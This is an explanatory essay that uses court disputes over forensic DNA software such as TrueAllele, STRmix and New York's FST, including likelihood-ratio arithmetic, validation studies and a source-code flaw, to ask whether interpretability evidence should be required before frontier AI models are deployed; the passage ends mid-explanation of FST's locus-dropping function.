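# What Courts' Handling of Black-Box Forensic Software Suggests for Requiring Interpretability Evidence in AI Deployment Decisions

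## Forensic software, the legal tests and the question for AI

In a federal firearms case from Pennsylvania, the state police crime laboratory could not say whether DNA swabbed from a gun matched the defendant, Hunter Anderson. A private company, Cybergenetics, ran the laboratory's data through its program TrueAllele, which calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in support of a match. The defence asked for TrueAllele's source code, the human-readable instructions its programmers wrote, but the trial court refused. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) upheld that refusal for the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit.

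American courts have heard disputes over programs like this one for about two decades. Most concern software that interprets DNA, and some concern the breath testers police use to estimate how much alcohol a driver has drunk. Prosecutors usually offer results from tests on samples whose true answer is known as evidence that the software works. Defendants reply that nobody independent has checked the code, and judges have ruled both ways. People who decide whether to release a powerful AI system face a similar problem because they can test what the system does but see much less of how it does it.

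### Mixed and weak DNA samples

A forensic DNA profile covers a tiny part of a person's DNA. The laboratory looks at about twenty fixed places, called loci, where a short sequence repeats, and counts the repeats. Each variant of a locus is called an allele and is named by its repeat count. Someone who has 13 repeats at a locus on the copy from one parent and 14 on the copy from the other has the genotype 13/14 at that locus.

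One person should show at most two alleles at a locus, so a third suggests that the sample is a DNA mixture, meaning that it contains DNA from two or more people. It is then difficult to work out which alleles came from whom. Three alleles might mean that one person left two and another left one, or that three people left one each. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares the task to separating fingerprints laid on top of one another.

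Weak samples make this worse. In the 1990s a laboratory needed thousands of cells to get a profile, as from a visible bloodstain; now it can use the few skin cells someone leaves on a handle. The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times before measuring it, and when it starts with so little, chance strongly affects which molecules get copied. An allele in the sample may be missing from the profile (drop-out), and a stray one, for instance from contamination, may appear in it (drop-in). Copying errors also sometimes produce false peaks, typically one repeat shorter or longer than the real allele, which can look just like a minor contributor's alleles.

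Probabilistic genotyping software uses a statistical model to judge whether a person's DNA is in a mixed or weak sample. Older statistical methods treated each possible genotype as either present or absent, which fails when an allele is missing. The newer programs instead weight each candidate combination of genotypes by the probability of seeing the profile if that combination were the true one (Gill, Benschop and colleagues, *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, 2021). TrueAllele and STRmix are the two most used in the United States. New York City's DNA laboratory developed a third, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), but no longer uses it.

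The analyst still makes choices, most importantly about how many people contributed DNA to the sample. The program then tries combinations of genotypes and weights each by how well it would explain the peaks. TrueAllele and STRmix also use the peaks' heights. According to *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, an explainer from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, many of these programs search by random simulation, so two runs on the same sample can give slightly different answers. They also return an answer however poor the sample is.

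### A likelihood ratio by hand

That answer is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that they did not.

A small example with invented frequencies shows where such numbers come from. Suppose one person left a weak sample, and the suspect's genotype is 13/14 at the first locus and 9/12 at the second.

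At the first locus, the sample shows alleles 13 and 14, which matches the suspect's genotype. If a stranger left the sample, the stranger must also have the genotype 13/14. Suppose 6 in 100 people do. The chance that neither allele drops out is the same whether the suspect or a stranger left the sample, so it cancels, and the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.06, or about 16.7.

At the second locus the sample shows only a 9. The suspect's 12 is missing. Suppose any single allele has a 20% chance of dropping out. If the suspect is the source, the 12 vanished and the 9 survived, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A stranger could produce the same result in two ways. If allele 9 has a frequency of 10%, then 1 person in 100 carries two copies of it and would almost always show a 9 alone. The method that Inman, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Lab Retriever*, built into their free program puts the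 chance of losing both copies at half of 0.2², leaving 0.98. Another 18 people in 100 carry a 9 and something else, and would show the 9 alone with probability 0.16. Altogether that makes

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.16 = 0.0386,

and the ratio is 0.16 / 0.0386, or 4.15.

Analysts treat the loci as independent, so they multiply the two ratios, and 16.7 × 4.15 is about 69. The data are about 69 times as probable if the suspect left the sample as if a stranger did.

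If the chance of drop-out is set to 1% instead of 20%, drop-out becomes an unlikely explanation for the missing 12. The second ratio falls to 0.84, so it now mildly supports the defence rather than the prosecution, and the total drops to 14, even though the sample and the suspect are the same. In Lab Retriever the user enters the chance of drop-out, and Inman and colleagues suggest trying a range of values. Other programs model drop-out internally.

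A second contributor weakens the evidence too. Kruijver, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating DNA Mixtures with Contributors from Different Populations Using Probabilistic Genotyping*, work through a locus where a two-person mixture shows alleles 11, 13 and 14. Four arrangements could explain it:

| First person | Second person | Weight | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13/14 | 11/11 | 0.30 | 0.0216 |
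| 11/14 | 11/13 | 0.27 | 0.0432 |
| 11/13 | 11/14 | 0.23 | 0.0432 |
| 11/11 | 13/14 | 0.20 | 0.0216 |

If two strangers left the mixture, the probability of the data is 0.0324, which is the sum of each weight times its share. If a 13/14 suspect was one of the two, the other person must be 11/11, as 36% of people are in this invented population. The suspect could be either the first or the second person, so the weight is the average of 0.30 and 0.20. The probability of the data is then 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, and the ratio is 0.09 / 0.0324, or 2.78. A clean sample from one person gave a ratio of 16.7 for the same genotype at the same population frequency.

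These numbers are small, but they are multiplied together across loci. Modern kits examine 20 loci or more, and an average ratio of only 4.5 at each of 20 loci gives a combined ratio of more than 11.5 trillion. A modest error in the same direction at every locus would compound in the same way.

A likelihood ratio is a statement about the data, but people easily mistake it for a statement about the suspect. Butler and colleagues illustrate the error with an old example, that a cow almost certainly has four legs but an animal with four legs is not almost certainly a cow. A likelihood ratio of a million does not mean the odds are a million to one that the suspect was there, because those odds also depend on everything else known about the case. The ratio also depends on what the analyst compares. In a textbook example that Butler and colleagues cite, one two-locus mixture gave a ratio of 4,143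 when the analyst assumed the victim's DNA was in it, and 8 when the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother.

### Method, code, program and test results

Arguments about whether anyone has checked "the software" tend to run together four separate things.

- The published method is the mathematics, as journal articles describe it. A statistician can tell from it whether the model is sensible.
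- The source code is one particular attempt to carry out the method. Only someone who reads it can see directly whether the programmers made mistakes or took shortcuts that the articles leave out.
- The running program is what the laboratory uses. Anyone with a copy can feed it samples and see what comes back, without ever seeing the code.
- The test results are records of what the program returned on samples that somebody chose, often the developer or a laboratory that had bought the program.

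Different programs can implement the same method in different code. Gill and colleagues describe two European programs, *EuroForMix* and *DNAStatistX*, that are based on the same theory but were written by separate teams. Inman and colleagues created Lab Retriever by rewriting another scientist's published program in a different programming language and redesigning parts of the algorithm for speed. A coding error made in that rewrite would not appear in the published formula, so someone who read only the formula would not find it. In *Anderson* the defence received the method, a chance to run the program, a log of changes to the code and the government's list of 42 studies, but not the code itself.

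A validation study tests a program on samples whose true answer is known. For example, a laboratory mixes DNA from volunteers, runs the mixtures through the program, and counts how often it misses a contributor or implicates someone whose DNA was not included. Verification checks whether the code does what its specification says. A program can pass verification and still fail validation if the code correctly implements a bad model. It can also do well in validation despite a fault in its code, if none of the test samples trigger the fault.

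Validation and verification are less interchangeable here than in most software. A validation study can show that a program seldom points to the wrong person, but it cannot check a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion against a correct value because, as Butler and colleagues put it, "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for a sample. Verification can at least establish whether the program computed the number its own method specifies. The Federal Judicial Center's explainer calls for both validation on samples of the same quality and complexity as the one in the case and separate scrutiny of the software itself.

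### How courts screen scientific evidence

Before a jury hears an expert, a judge may have to decide whether the expert's method is good enough. The older American test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision that kept out lie-detector evidence because the technique lacked "general acceptance" among scientists. Under *Frye*, the judge can largely go by how many scientists in the relevant field accept the method, so the result depends heavily on which scientists are counted. Some state courts, including New York's, still use this test.

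In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), a case about whether a nausea drug had caused birth defects, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye* in federal trials. Federal judges must now assess reliability themselves. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the standard reference manual for federal judges, lists the factors *Daubert* offered as a guide: whether the technique has been or can be tested, peer review and publication, the error rate, the existence of standards, and general acceptance, which is now only one factor among several.

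*Daubert* interpreted Rule 702, which now requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. An amendment in 2000 wrote the substance of *Daubert* into the rule, and another in 2023 stressed that the judge, not the jury, must make these findings.

Source code is not part of the *Frye* test or the *Daubert* factors, so lawyers have had to argue about whether a technique counts as tested, or as accepted, when almost nobody outside the company has read the code.

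Nobody has read the code, usually because the developer calls it a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential. Crime laboratories that use Cybergenetics' program TrueAllele do not get its code, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Murphy (2024) reports that the lead developer said in 2019 that only one other person had ever seen it.

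A court can issue a protective order, which lets named people inspect secret material on condition that they keep it confidential. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania used one in *United States v. Ellis* to let defence experts examine TrueAllele's code. Such orders give courts an option between publishing the code and hiding it, though their terms determine how much an expert can check.

### The question for AI

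Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, note that people call an AI system a "black box" either because its makers conceal how it works or because it is too complex for anyone to understand. With forensic source code, the main obstacle is secrecy. Programmers wrote the code, and other programmers can read it, even if slowly, once a court gives them access.

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is a black box because it is both secret and complex. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a vast collection of numbers learned in training rather than chosen individually by programmers. The developer can look at every number and still have little idea why the model gave a particular answer. Giving the weights to an outside expert would end the secrecy but not the complexity. Interpretability research tries to reduce the complexity by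 working out what a model's internal activity represents and does.

Evidence about such a model is broadly either behavioural or internal. Behavioural evidence comes only from what the model outputs or does, as when TrueAllele is run on a known mixture. Internal evidence comes from the model's weights or its internal activity as it runs. An outside examiner with black-box access can only query the system, roughly as Anderson's lawyers could. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect the model's internals and alter them to see what changes.

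All of this informs a deployment decision, which is whether to release a model or allow a particular use of it. The developer normally decides, and a regulator may also do so where the law provides for one. Auditors examine the model on behalf of either and supply evidence. Unlike a trial, the process has no defendant who can demand the code, and the decision may affect millions of people at once.

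The question is whether regulators and auditors should require evidence about a frontier model's internals before it is deployed, or whether good enough behavioural tests should suffice. If they should require such evidence, the next question is what form it should take.

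## Tests on known samples and comparisons between programs

In *Anderson*, the government defended TrueAllele's likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion with validation studies and a comparison against five other programs. The studies are good evidence that TrueAllele seldom implicates a stranger. They are much weaker evidence for the size of the ratio, and almost no evidence for the tiny error rate reported with it.

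### How a validation study works

Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022), in *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, followed the usual method. They made mixtures of two to five people's DNA with a range of proportions and peak heights, and ran more than 2,600 analyses on over 280 profiles.

In such a study, researchers use the program to compute a ratio for people who contributed to the mixture and for people who did not. A ratio below 1 for a contributor is a false negative, and a ratio above 1 for a non-contributor is a false positive. Testing contributors is expensive because someone has to mix and process real DNA, but a computer can generate any number of non-contributor genotypes at almost no cost.

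Counting errors only checks which side of 1 the ratio falls on. Researchers also check whether the ratio moves towards 1 as the sample gets weaker or contains more people's DNA. A stricter test is calibration, meaning whether the sizes of the ratios are right on average. If they are, a ratio of about 1,000 turns up a thousand times as often for contributors as for non-contributors.

Calibrating large ratios takes many tests. Butler and colleagues, in their review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quote a 2024 article stating that calibrating a ratio of a billion requires more than a billion non-contributor tests, unless researchers use a statistical shortcut.

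### The Virginia study

TrueAllele's best-known error rate comes from *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014). Mark Perlin invented TrueAllele, founded Cybergenetics and testified for the government in *Anderson*.

In 2011 Virginia's state laboratory identified 375 criminal cases in which a new, stricter rule for reading DNA mixtures by hand had made the result inconclusive or less informative. It arranged for Cybergenetics to run its TrueAllele program on mixtures from 144 of the cases, and the company reported on 92 items of evidence in 72 cases. The program inferred probable genotypes for each mixture without using any suspect's profile. Analysts then made 111 comparisons between these genotypes and those of known people, and 101 of the comparisons gave a match.

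These were real cases, so nobody knew for certain who had left the DNA. To test for false positives, the researchers therefore generated 10,000 random genotypes for each of three populations (Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), using Virginia's allele frequencies. They compared each one with the 101 evidence genotypes that had produced a match, which made 3.03 million comparisons in which the correct result was exclusion.

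| Likelihood ratio for an invented person | Comparisons out of 3.03 million |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | 133 |
| 10 or more | 33 |
| 100 or more | 5 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 |

The false-positive rate was 0.0044%, which Perlin and colleagues reported as under 0.005%, and the largest false ratio was about 6,000. For comparison, Perlin told the court in *Anderson* that people who interpret DNA by hand are wrong 2% to 6% of the time.

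This is a strong result, but a program that confidently inferred the wrong genotype from a mixture would also do well on this test, because a random stranger would rarely have the wrong genotype either. The 101 matches are better evidence against that possibility. TrueAllele inferred genotypes without seeing the suspects' profiles, and the suspects would hardly ever have matched if those inferences were badly wrong. Still, the researchers could not confirm any single match. They argued that the matches must be real because false positives were so rare.

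When the researchers ran TrueAllele twice on the same data, the two likelihood ratios typically differed by about a factor of 2. That shows the program is consistent, but a wrong method can be consistent too. To show accuracy, the researchers argued that the logarithms of the ratios should spread out evenly over a varied enough set of mixtures, and a statistical test found no significant departure from an even spread. This is a weak test, because if TrueAllele had squared every ratio, turning a million into a trillion, the logarithms would have doubled and spread out just as evenly.

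The Virginia study was one of 42 validation studies that the government listed in *Anderson*. Eight of the 42 were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of those eight. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) made the same count from a draft of NIST's review and noted that Perlin and two Cybergenetics employees are thanked for their guidance in the eighth. Judge Bove thought the authorship mattered little because anonymous independent scientists had reviewed the papers. But peer reviewers normally read the manuscript without rerunning the tests. In the Virginia study, the state laboratory picked the cases, but Cybergenetics ran the program, and the likelihood ratios came from the company's own reports.

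### One in 146 trillion

Perlin also gave the court an error rate of about 1 in 146 trillion for the specific result against Anderson. In his 2026 Forensic Magazine column, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, he explains that this means "only 1 in 146 trillion people would match as strongly." Only about 8 billion people are alive, so the figure cannot have come from counting matches among real people.

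If a program gives no false positives in N independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/N, but the tests alone don't support a stronger claim. This is because a program with a false positive rate of r has a (1 − r)^N chance of producing none in N tests. That chance is close to e^(−Nr), which drops to 5% when Nr is about 3.

The government offered Anderson's lawyers a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. Judge Bove's opinion mentions no results from them. If the defence had tested each profile once and found no errors, the results would have supported an error rate below about 1 in 9,000. Supporting an error rate below 1 in 146 trillion would take 438 trillion tests without an error.

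Even a bound of 1 in 9,000 would be generous for this case, because the sample from the gun was a four-person mixture and most test profiles are much simpler. The largest public collection, Rutgers University's PROVEDIt, has almost 25,000 profiles, but 79% of them are single-person profiles. Testing each of its 1,254 four-person mixtures once could support a bound of about 1 in 420.

The Virginia study's 3.03 million comparisons do not solve this problem, because they reuse the same 101 evidence genotypes and so are not independent. If TrueAllele badly misread one mixture in 200, there would be a 60% chance that none of the 101 was affected, and comparing them with more simulated strangers would not change that chance.

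The figure of 1 in 146 trillion must therefore come from a calculation. A short proof shows why such calculations give such small numbers.

For each mixture, TrueAllele gives every possible genotype g a probability q(g) that the contributor has it. The population database gives p(g), the share of people with that genotype. Perlin and colleagues define the likelihood ratio for a suspect with genotype g as q(g)/p(g). In their worked example, the program gave genotype 10/12 at one locus a probability of 98%. About 2.7% of people have that genotype, so the ratio is 37 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

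Now pick an innocent stranger at random. The stranger gets a ratio of x or more only by having a genotype for which q(g) is at least x times p(g). For each of those genotypes, p(g) is at most q(g)/x. Adding them up gives

chance of a ratio of x or more = sum of p(g) ≤ (sum of q(g)) / x ≤ 1/x,

since the probabilities q(g) cannot add up to more than 1. A random stranger therefore reaches a ratio of 11.5 trillion at most once in 11.5 trillion tries.

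Perlin's 1 in 146 trillion is well below that limit. In a commentary on a critical article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) explain that TrueAllele computes the distribution of likelihood ratios and calculates error rates from it.

The proof uses no test results, but it does assume that the program's model of the population is right and that the code calculates the ratio correctly, and either assumption can be wrong.

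- The proof assumes that an innocent suspect is a random stranger. Full brothers inherit the same two copies at any given locus one time in four, so across 20 independent loci they share every genotype at least once in 1.1 trillion pairs. Suppose a clean sample from one person gives a ratio of 10^20. At most one stranger in 10^20 would reach that ratio, but the source's brother would reach it at least 90 million times as often.
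- The genotype frequency p(g) is a product of many smaller frequencies, one for each locus. When the product is one in trillions, no survey of real people can confirm it.
- If a coding fault multiplied every ratio by 1,000, the ceiling for strangers would rise from 1/x to 1,000/x.

The proof holds even if q(g) is wrong, so even a program with a poor model of the peaks will rarely give a stranger an enormous ratio. Butler and colleagues quote Slooten, a researcher at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, as saying that a worse model finds less evidence against real contributors but "will never produce strong evidence for many non-contributors." A low rate of false matches with strangers therefore does not show that the peak model is good. If that model is poor, the ratio for a particular suspect may be far too large or too small, and a test on random strangers may not reveal the error.

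Developers can test large ratios with a shortcut called importance sampling. The computer generates non-contributors whose DNA profiles resemble the mixture, then gives less weight to those who should be rarer. Gill and colleagues list several STRmix validations that used either this method or very large numbers of ordinary non-contributor tests. Importance sampling can catch mistakes in the program's arithmetic, but it cannot test whether the population model is right, because the weights come from that model.

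The figure of 1 in 146 trillion is the chance of a coincidental match with a stranger, assuming the population model is correct. It leaves out every other way of implicating the wrong person, such as a swapped tube, contamination or a bad choice by the analyst. Perlin and colleagues cite an error rate of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, for laboratories in which two people check easy reference samples, each from a single person. Presumably few of those errors would point to an innocent suspect. But even if only one in a million did, such an error would be about 73,000 times as likely as a coincidental match.

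Anderson's lawyers objected that TrueAllele's error rates ignored operator mistakes and faults in the code. Judge Bove dismissed this as speculation because the defence had not tied it to any actual fault in the program. That is a fair criticism of the defence's evidence, but a calculation about coincidental matches is still not a measured error rate for the whole process.

### NIST's review of the evidence

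NIST set out to judge from public data how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is. After two rounds of public comments on a 2021 draft, Butler and colleagues concluded that they could not do this for the likelihood ratios the programs produce, mainly because no true ratio exists to compare them with. They added that more public data would not change this.

They still think tests are essential, and they call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for the job. But they object to asking whether a program is reliable without specifying the sample. They say reliability is a matter of degree and depends on how many people contributed DNA, how much each left, how degraded it is and how many alleles the contributors share. A program may do very well on a sample with plenty of DNA from two people and badly on one with a few cells from four.

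In proficiency tests, laboratories analyse samples that an outside provider has prepared. Participants generally do very well, but most of the mixtures contain DNA from only two people, and plenty of it. A recent test used a four-person mixture with missing alleles. Participants put the number of contributors at three to five, and their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to 10^28. Seven results wrongly excluded a true contributor.

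For the same reason, Butler and colleagues reject applying an overall success rate to a single case. If, for example, 95% of a study's samples are easy and produce no errors, and the program gets 10% of the hard ones wrong, the overall error rate is only 0.5%. A defendant whose sample is one of the hard ones faces an error rate of 10%, twenty times higher. The relevant measure is the program's performance on known samples like the one in the case.

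Outsiders usually cannot tell from published tests how well a program performs on a given kind of sample. The review by Butler and colleagues covers 72 published studies and 20 summaries of laboratories' own validation work. Many show results only as graphs, without the individual likelihood ratios, and many leave out the contributors' genotypes, so a reader cannot tell how many alleles the contributors shared. The review lists 14 pieces of information its authors would want for each test, including the amount of DNA, its condition, the assumed number of contributors and the program's settings. Official auditors check whether a laboratory has done the required types of study, but they have no procedure for judging how well the program performed in them.

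Publishing the details is possible. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which three laboratories ran STRmix on the same 265 profiles. The study published every laboratory's ratios for 913 comparisons with contributors and 56,857 with non-contributors. More than 92% of the ratios agreed to within a factor of ten.

Several laboratories invited the NIST team to look at their validation data in private, and the team declined. They wrote that a private visit would only replace "trust the laboratory" with "trust the NIST authors who have looked at the laboratory data". This may be a little harsh, since a competent reviewer with no stake in the product is more credible than the vendor, but nobody else could have checked the reviewer's conclusion. The public would likewise be unable to check the conclusion of a regulator who read an AI company's test results in confidence.

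In *Anderson*, the defence relied on another court's use of the NIST draft. Judge Bove pointed out that the final version had dropped the draft's criticism that there were no accepted criteria for complex, low-level mixtures. The final version kept the complaint about public data, but in Judge Bove's view federal law does not require that kind of outside review for admissibility.

### Five other programs and the gun

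If no true ratio exists, a natural alternative is to check whether other programs give the same answer. Cybergenetics ran five other programs on the data from the gun, and the court accepted the results as support for TrueAllele. Judge Bove described each ratio as "similar" to TrueAllele's. Perlin's column gives the figures.

| Program | Uses peak heights | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | No | 1,710 |
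| Lab Retriever | No | 2,300 |
| LRmix | No | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | Yes | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | Yes | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | Yes | 17.2 trillion |

All six ratios favour the view that Anderson's DNA was on the gun, but it is hard to see how 1,710 and 11.5 trillion are otherwise similar. By the 1/x ceiling, up to 58 strangers in a city of 100,000 people could reach a ratio of 1,710. A ratio of 11.5 trillion would effectively rule out a coincidental match with any stranger on Earth.

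Much of the gap comes from the type of model. Discrete programs consider only which alleles appear in the sample, while continuous programs also use peak heights, which help show which alleles came from the same person. Perlin and colleagues' worked example has two peaks about 600 units high, for alleles 7 and 14, and two about 300 units high, for alleles 10 and 12. The heights suggest that one person has the genotype 7/14 and another, who left half as much DNA, has 10/12. TrueAllele used this information to reach its ratio of 37 for a suspect with 10/12. An older method that ignores heights must allow for ten possible genotypes and gives a ratio of 4.

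The discrete programs in the table are less crude than that older method, but they lose information for the same reason. A ninefold difference at each of ten loci multiplies to about 3.5 billion, roughly the scale of the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

The type of model cannot fully explain these differences, though. LRmix and Lab Retriever both ignore peak heights, yet LRmix's ratio is nearly 50,000 times Lab Retriever's. LRmix does not always give higher ratios, either. Butler and colleagues describe a 2014 comparison of three discrete programs in which LRmix's ratio for a three-person scenario was about 100,000 times lower than the other two. Results from discrete programs depend heavily on how the programs treat drop-out, and Perlin's column does not give the settings used to produce the table.

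The comparison is still useful evidence against a gross coding error. Separate teams wrote EuroForMix and likeLTD, and their continuous versions came within a factor of five of TrueAllele, which would be very unlikely if such an error had produced the 11.5 trillion. But all the programs used the same laboratory data and share basic assumptions, such as that the loci are independent. If the data or one of those assumptions was wrong, all six results could be wrong. And since nobody knows whose DNA was on the gun, agreement between the programs cannot establish that the answer was correct.

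### When programs disagree

Comparing programs on samples with known contributors is more informative. Greenspoon and colleagues (2024), in *A tale of two PG systems*, ran TrueAllele and STRmix on 48 laboratory-made mixtures and compared 152 likelihood ratios. The programs reached the same conclusion (for the person, against the person or inconclusive) in about 91% of the comparisons. The likelihood ratios themselves agreed much less closely. Butler and colleagues report that only 52% of the pairs were within a factor of 100 and 26% differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

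The worst case was a four-person mixture with a small amount of degraded DNA. TrueAllele's result strongly favoured exclusion, STRmix's strongly favoured inclusion, and the two likelihood ratios differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. Greenspoon and colleagues attributed this to how each program handles missing alleles and stutter, the false peaks that copying errors produce next to real ones.

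Other pairs of programs agree more closely. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, describes likelihood ratios from STRmix and EuroForMix as generally within a factor of ten of each other for mixtures. Comparing programs can also reveal coding mistakes that running one program alone may not. In a 2021 study that Butler and colleagues describe, researchers examined cases where these two programs diverged and found that EuroForMix's programmers had coded part of its treatment of stutter incorrectly.

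It is not always easy to say why two programs differ. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a criminal case in which TrueAllele and STRmix had analysed the same weak sample. Both favoured excluding the defendant, but STRmix's ratio was 24 and TrueAllele's was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson went through the results locus by locus and traced the gap to small differences in the models, their settings and the laboratory's thresholds, and to an "ad hoc procedure" that TrueAllele used at some loci. Thompson concluded that the results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

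Perlin, Butt and Wilson replied that the programs had received different data. Laboratories usually set a threshold and ignore peaks below it as possible noise. STRmix had used 24 peaks at 14 loci, while TrueAllele, which needs no such threshold, had used 210 peaks at 21 loci. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson*, likewise argued that more similar inputs give more similar outputs. They also disagreed with Thompson about how to report results when there could have been two or three contributors. Thompson wanted laboratories to report a ratio for each possibility, while they preferred a single ratio that combined the possibilities.

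The replies explain the gap quite well, but they do not make it less worrying. Perlin, Butt and Wilson reran STRmix on the same sample at several thresholds, a setting that the laboratory chooses. At the highest threshold, the ratio in favour of exclusion was 3.35. At a much lower one, it was 30.5 million, about nine million times larger. When they lowered the threshold again and added another 16 peaks, the ratio fell to 4.8 million, so more data did not always produce a larger ratio.

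Both programs' results at least supported the same conclusion in that case, but not in *People v. Hillary*, a New York murder prosecution that went to trial in 2016. TrueAllele's result for DNA from under the victim's fingernails was inconclusive, while STRmix's implicated the defendant. The judge excluded the STRmix evidence because the state police laboratory that had produced the data had not validated the program for its own use. Nobody had tested STRmix under the conditions in which the prosecution wanted to rely on it, so the judge did not have to decide which program was right.

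### Letting the defence choose the tests

NIST's review, Thompson's article and *Hillary* all contain the complaint that the program passed tests on samples that may not resemble the one in the case. Abebe and colleagues propose to solve this by letting the defence choose the test samples.

A validation study describes a program's performance across a broad collection of samples, but a court wants to know whether the program is right about one particular sample. Suppose a program is right about 99% of mixtures and always wrong about the other 1%. Its overall record is excellent, but it is certain to fail if the defendant's sample belongs to the 1%.

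Their proposal, called robust adversarial testing, has a formal definition. Let A be the program and Q a collection of test samples of some particular type. The function check(A, Q) returns "pass" if the program performs acceptably on Q, and "fail" otherwise. The defence picks a family F of such collections. The program passes the whole test only if

check(A, Q) = pass for every Q in F.

One bad collection is enough to sink it, so a good average cannot hide a weak spot.

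In practice, the defence would first gather the available test data, for example from PROVEDIt and published validation studies. It would then pick out collections of samples that resemble the one in the case. If the case sample contained about 100 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), one collection might be all the test samples with 95 to 105 picograms. Another might match the number of contributors, and a third might match both. Finally, the defence would choose a measure of performance, such as the rate of false inclusions, and a threshold for passing.

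Abebe and colleagues prefer letting the defence test the software to relying on source code alone. Reading the code may reveal programming mistakes, but someone who cannot run the program learns little about how often it goes wrong. They also doubt that neutral bodies would search for flaws as hard as a defence lawyer, whose job is to find them. They want public defenders' offices to hire technical staff, and academics to build testing tools that lawyers can use without starting from scratch in each case.

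One objection is that a defence team could fill F with samples on which it already knows the program fails. Abebe and colleagues answer that the rules of evidence would let a judge exclude irrelevant tests, but they admit that their framework does not settle what happens when the prosecution disputes the choice of samples. Another objection is that the defence needs a copy of the program, suitable data and an expert. In *Anderson* the defence had two experts and an offer of both a computer running TrueAllele and a large set of profiles. Its ability to run tests was what mattered to Judge Bove.

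The hardest problem is a shortage of data, because the more closely samples have to match the case, the fewer there are. Abebe and colleagues would count a collection too small for a confident answer as a failure, reasoning that nobody has properly validated the program for such samples. Suppose Anderson's lawyers had demanded an error rate below 1 in 1,000 on four-person mixtures, with each mixture counting once. By the 3/N rule, that would take 3,000 tests without an error. PROVEDIt has only 1,254 four-person mixtures, and fewer would match the amount and condition of the DNA in the case. On that data alone, TrueAllele would have failed however well it performed. A prosecutor would call this unreasonable, but a defendant facing prison because of evidence from a four-person mixture might disagree.

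## What inspection of source code found

A defence team can test a program without reading its code, but many defence experts want to do both. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020), software experts hired by the defence in *United States v. Ellis*, told the court that flaws in STRmix, FST and breath testers "frequently went undiscovered until the source code was reviewed" in litigation. That is true of FST and one breath tester, but probably not of STRmix's best-known faults. The inspection of TrueAllele that followed in *Ellis* gave the defence no specific fault to cite in *Anderson*.

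### The change to New York's FST

The New York City medical examiner's laboratory built FST. The state's forensic science commission approved the program based on a validation study that the laboratory designed and ran itself. The study compared 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA with the DNA of their known contributors and of 1,246 people who had not contributed.

The laboratory began using FST on real cases in April 2011 and took it offline almost at once. According to a 2017 affidavit by Eugene Lien, a technical leader there, staff had found a problem in the program's mathematics that could skew results, so they had parts of it recoded (Route Fifty, *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*, 2017). FST was back in use by July. The laboratory did not tell the commission about the change or repeat the full validation study. Lien maintained that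 the change had not affected the program's methodology.

The laboratory instead ran a "performance check", which compared the old and new versions on twelve samples, according to *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019). In two samples, the new version left out one locus that the old version had counted.

Defence lawyers spent years asking for FST's source code. The laboratory refused, calling the code proprietary, even when the lawyers offered to accept a protective order. It also withheld the executable program. During that time it used FST in about 1,350 cases, including some for the roughly 50 other jurisdictions that sent it samples.

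The refusals ended with *United States v. Johnson*, a federal gun case. Police had found two guns in the Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for Johnson's DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to hand over the code, under a protective order that barred the defence from discussing it. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer at a forensic consulting firm, read it for the defence and found a function that could discard data without notifying anyone. In October 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica asked for the code to be made public, Caproni lifted the protective order and ProPublica posted the code online.

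### How the function dropped a locus

The function runs before FST calculates a ratio. At each locus, it lists every allele that appears in any of the laboratory's repeat tests of the sample, then adds up their frequencies in each of four reference populations. If the total reaches 97% in any one population, the function deletes the locus from the sample's profile and from every profile FST is comparing with it. FST then multiplies the ratios for the remaining loci without warning the analyst.

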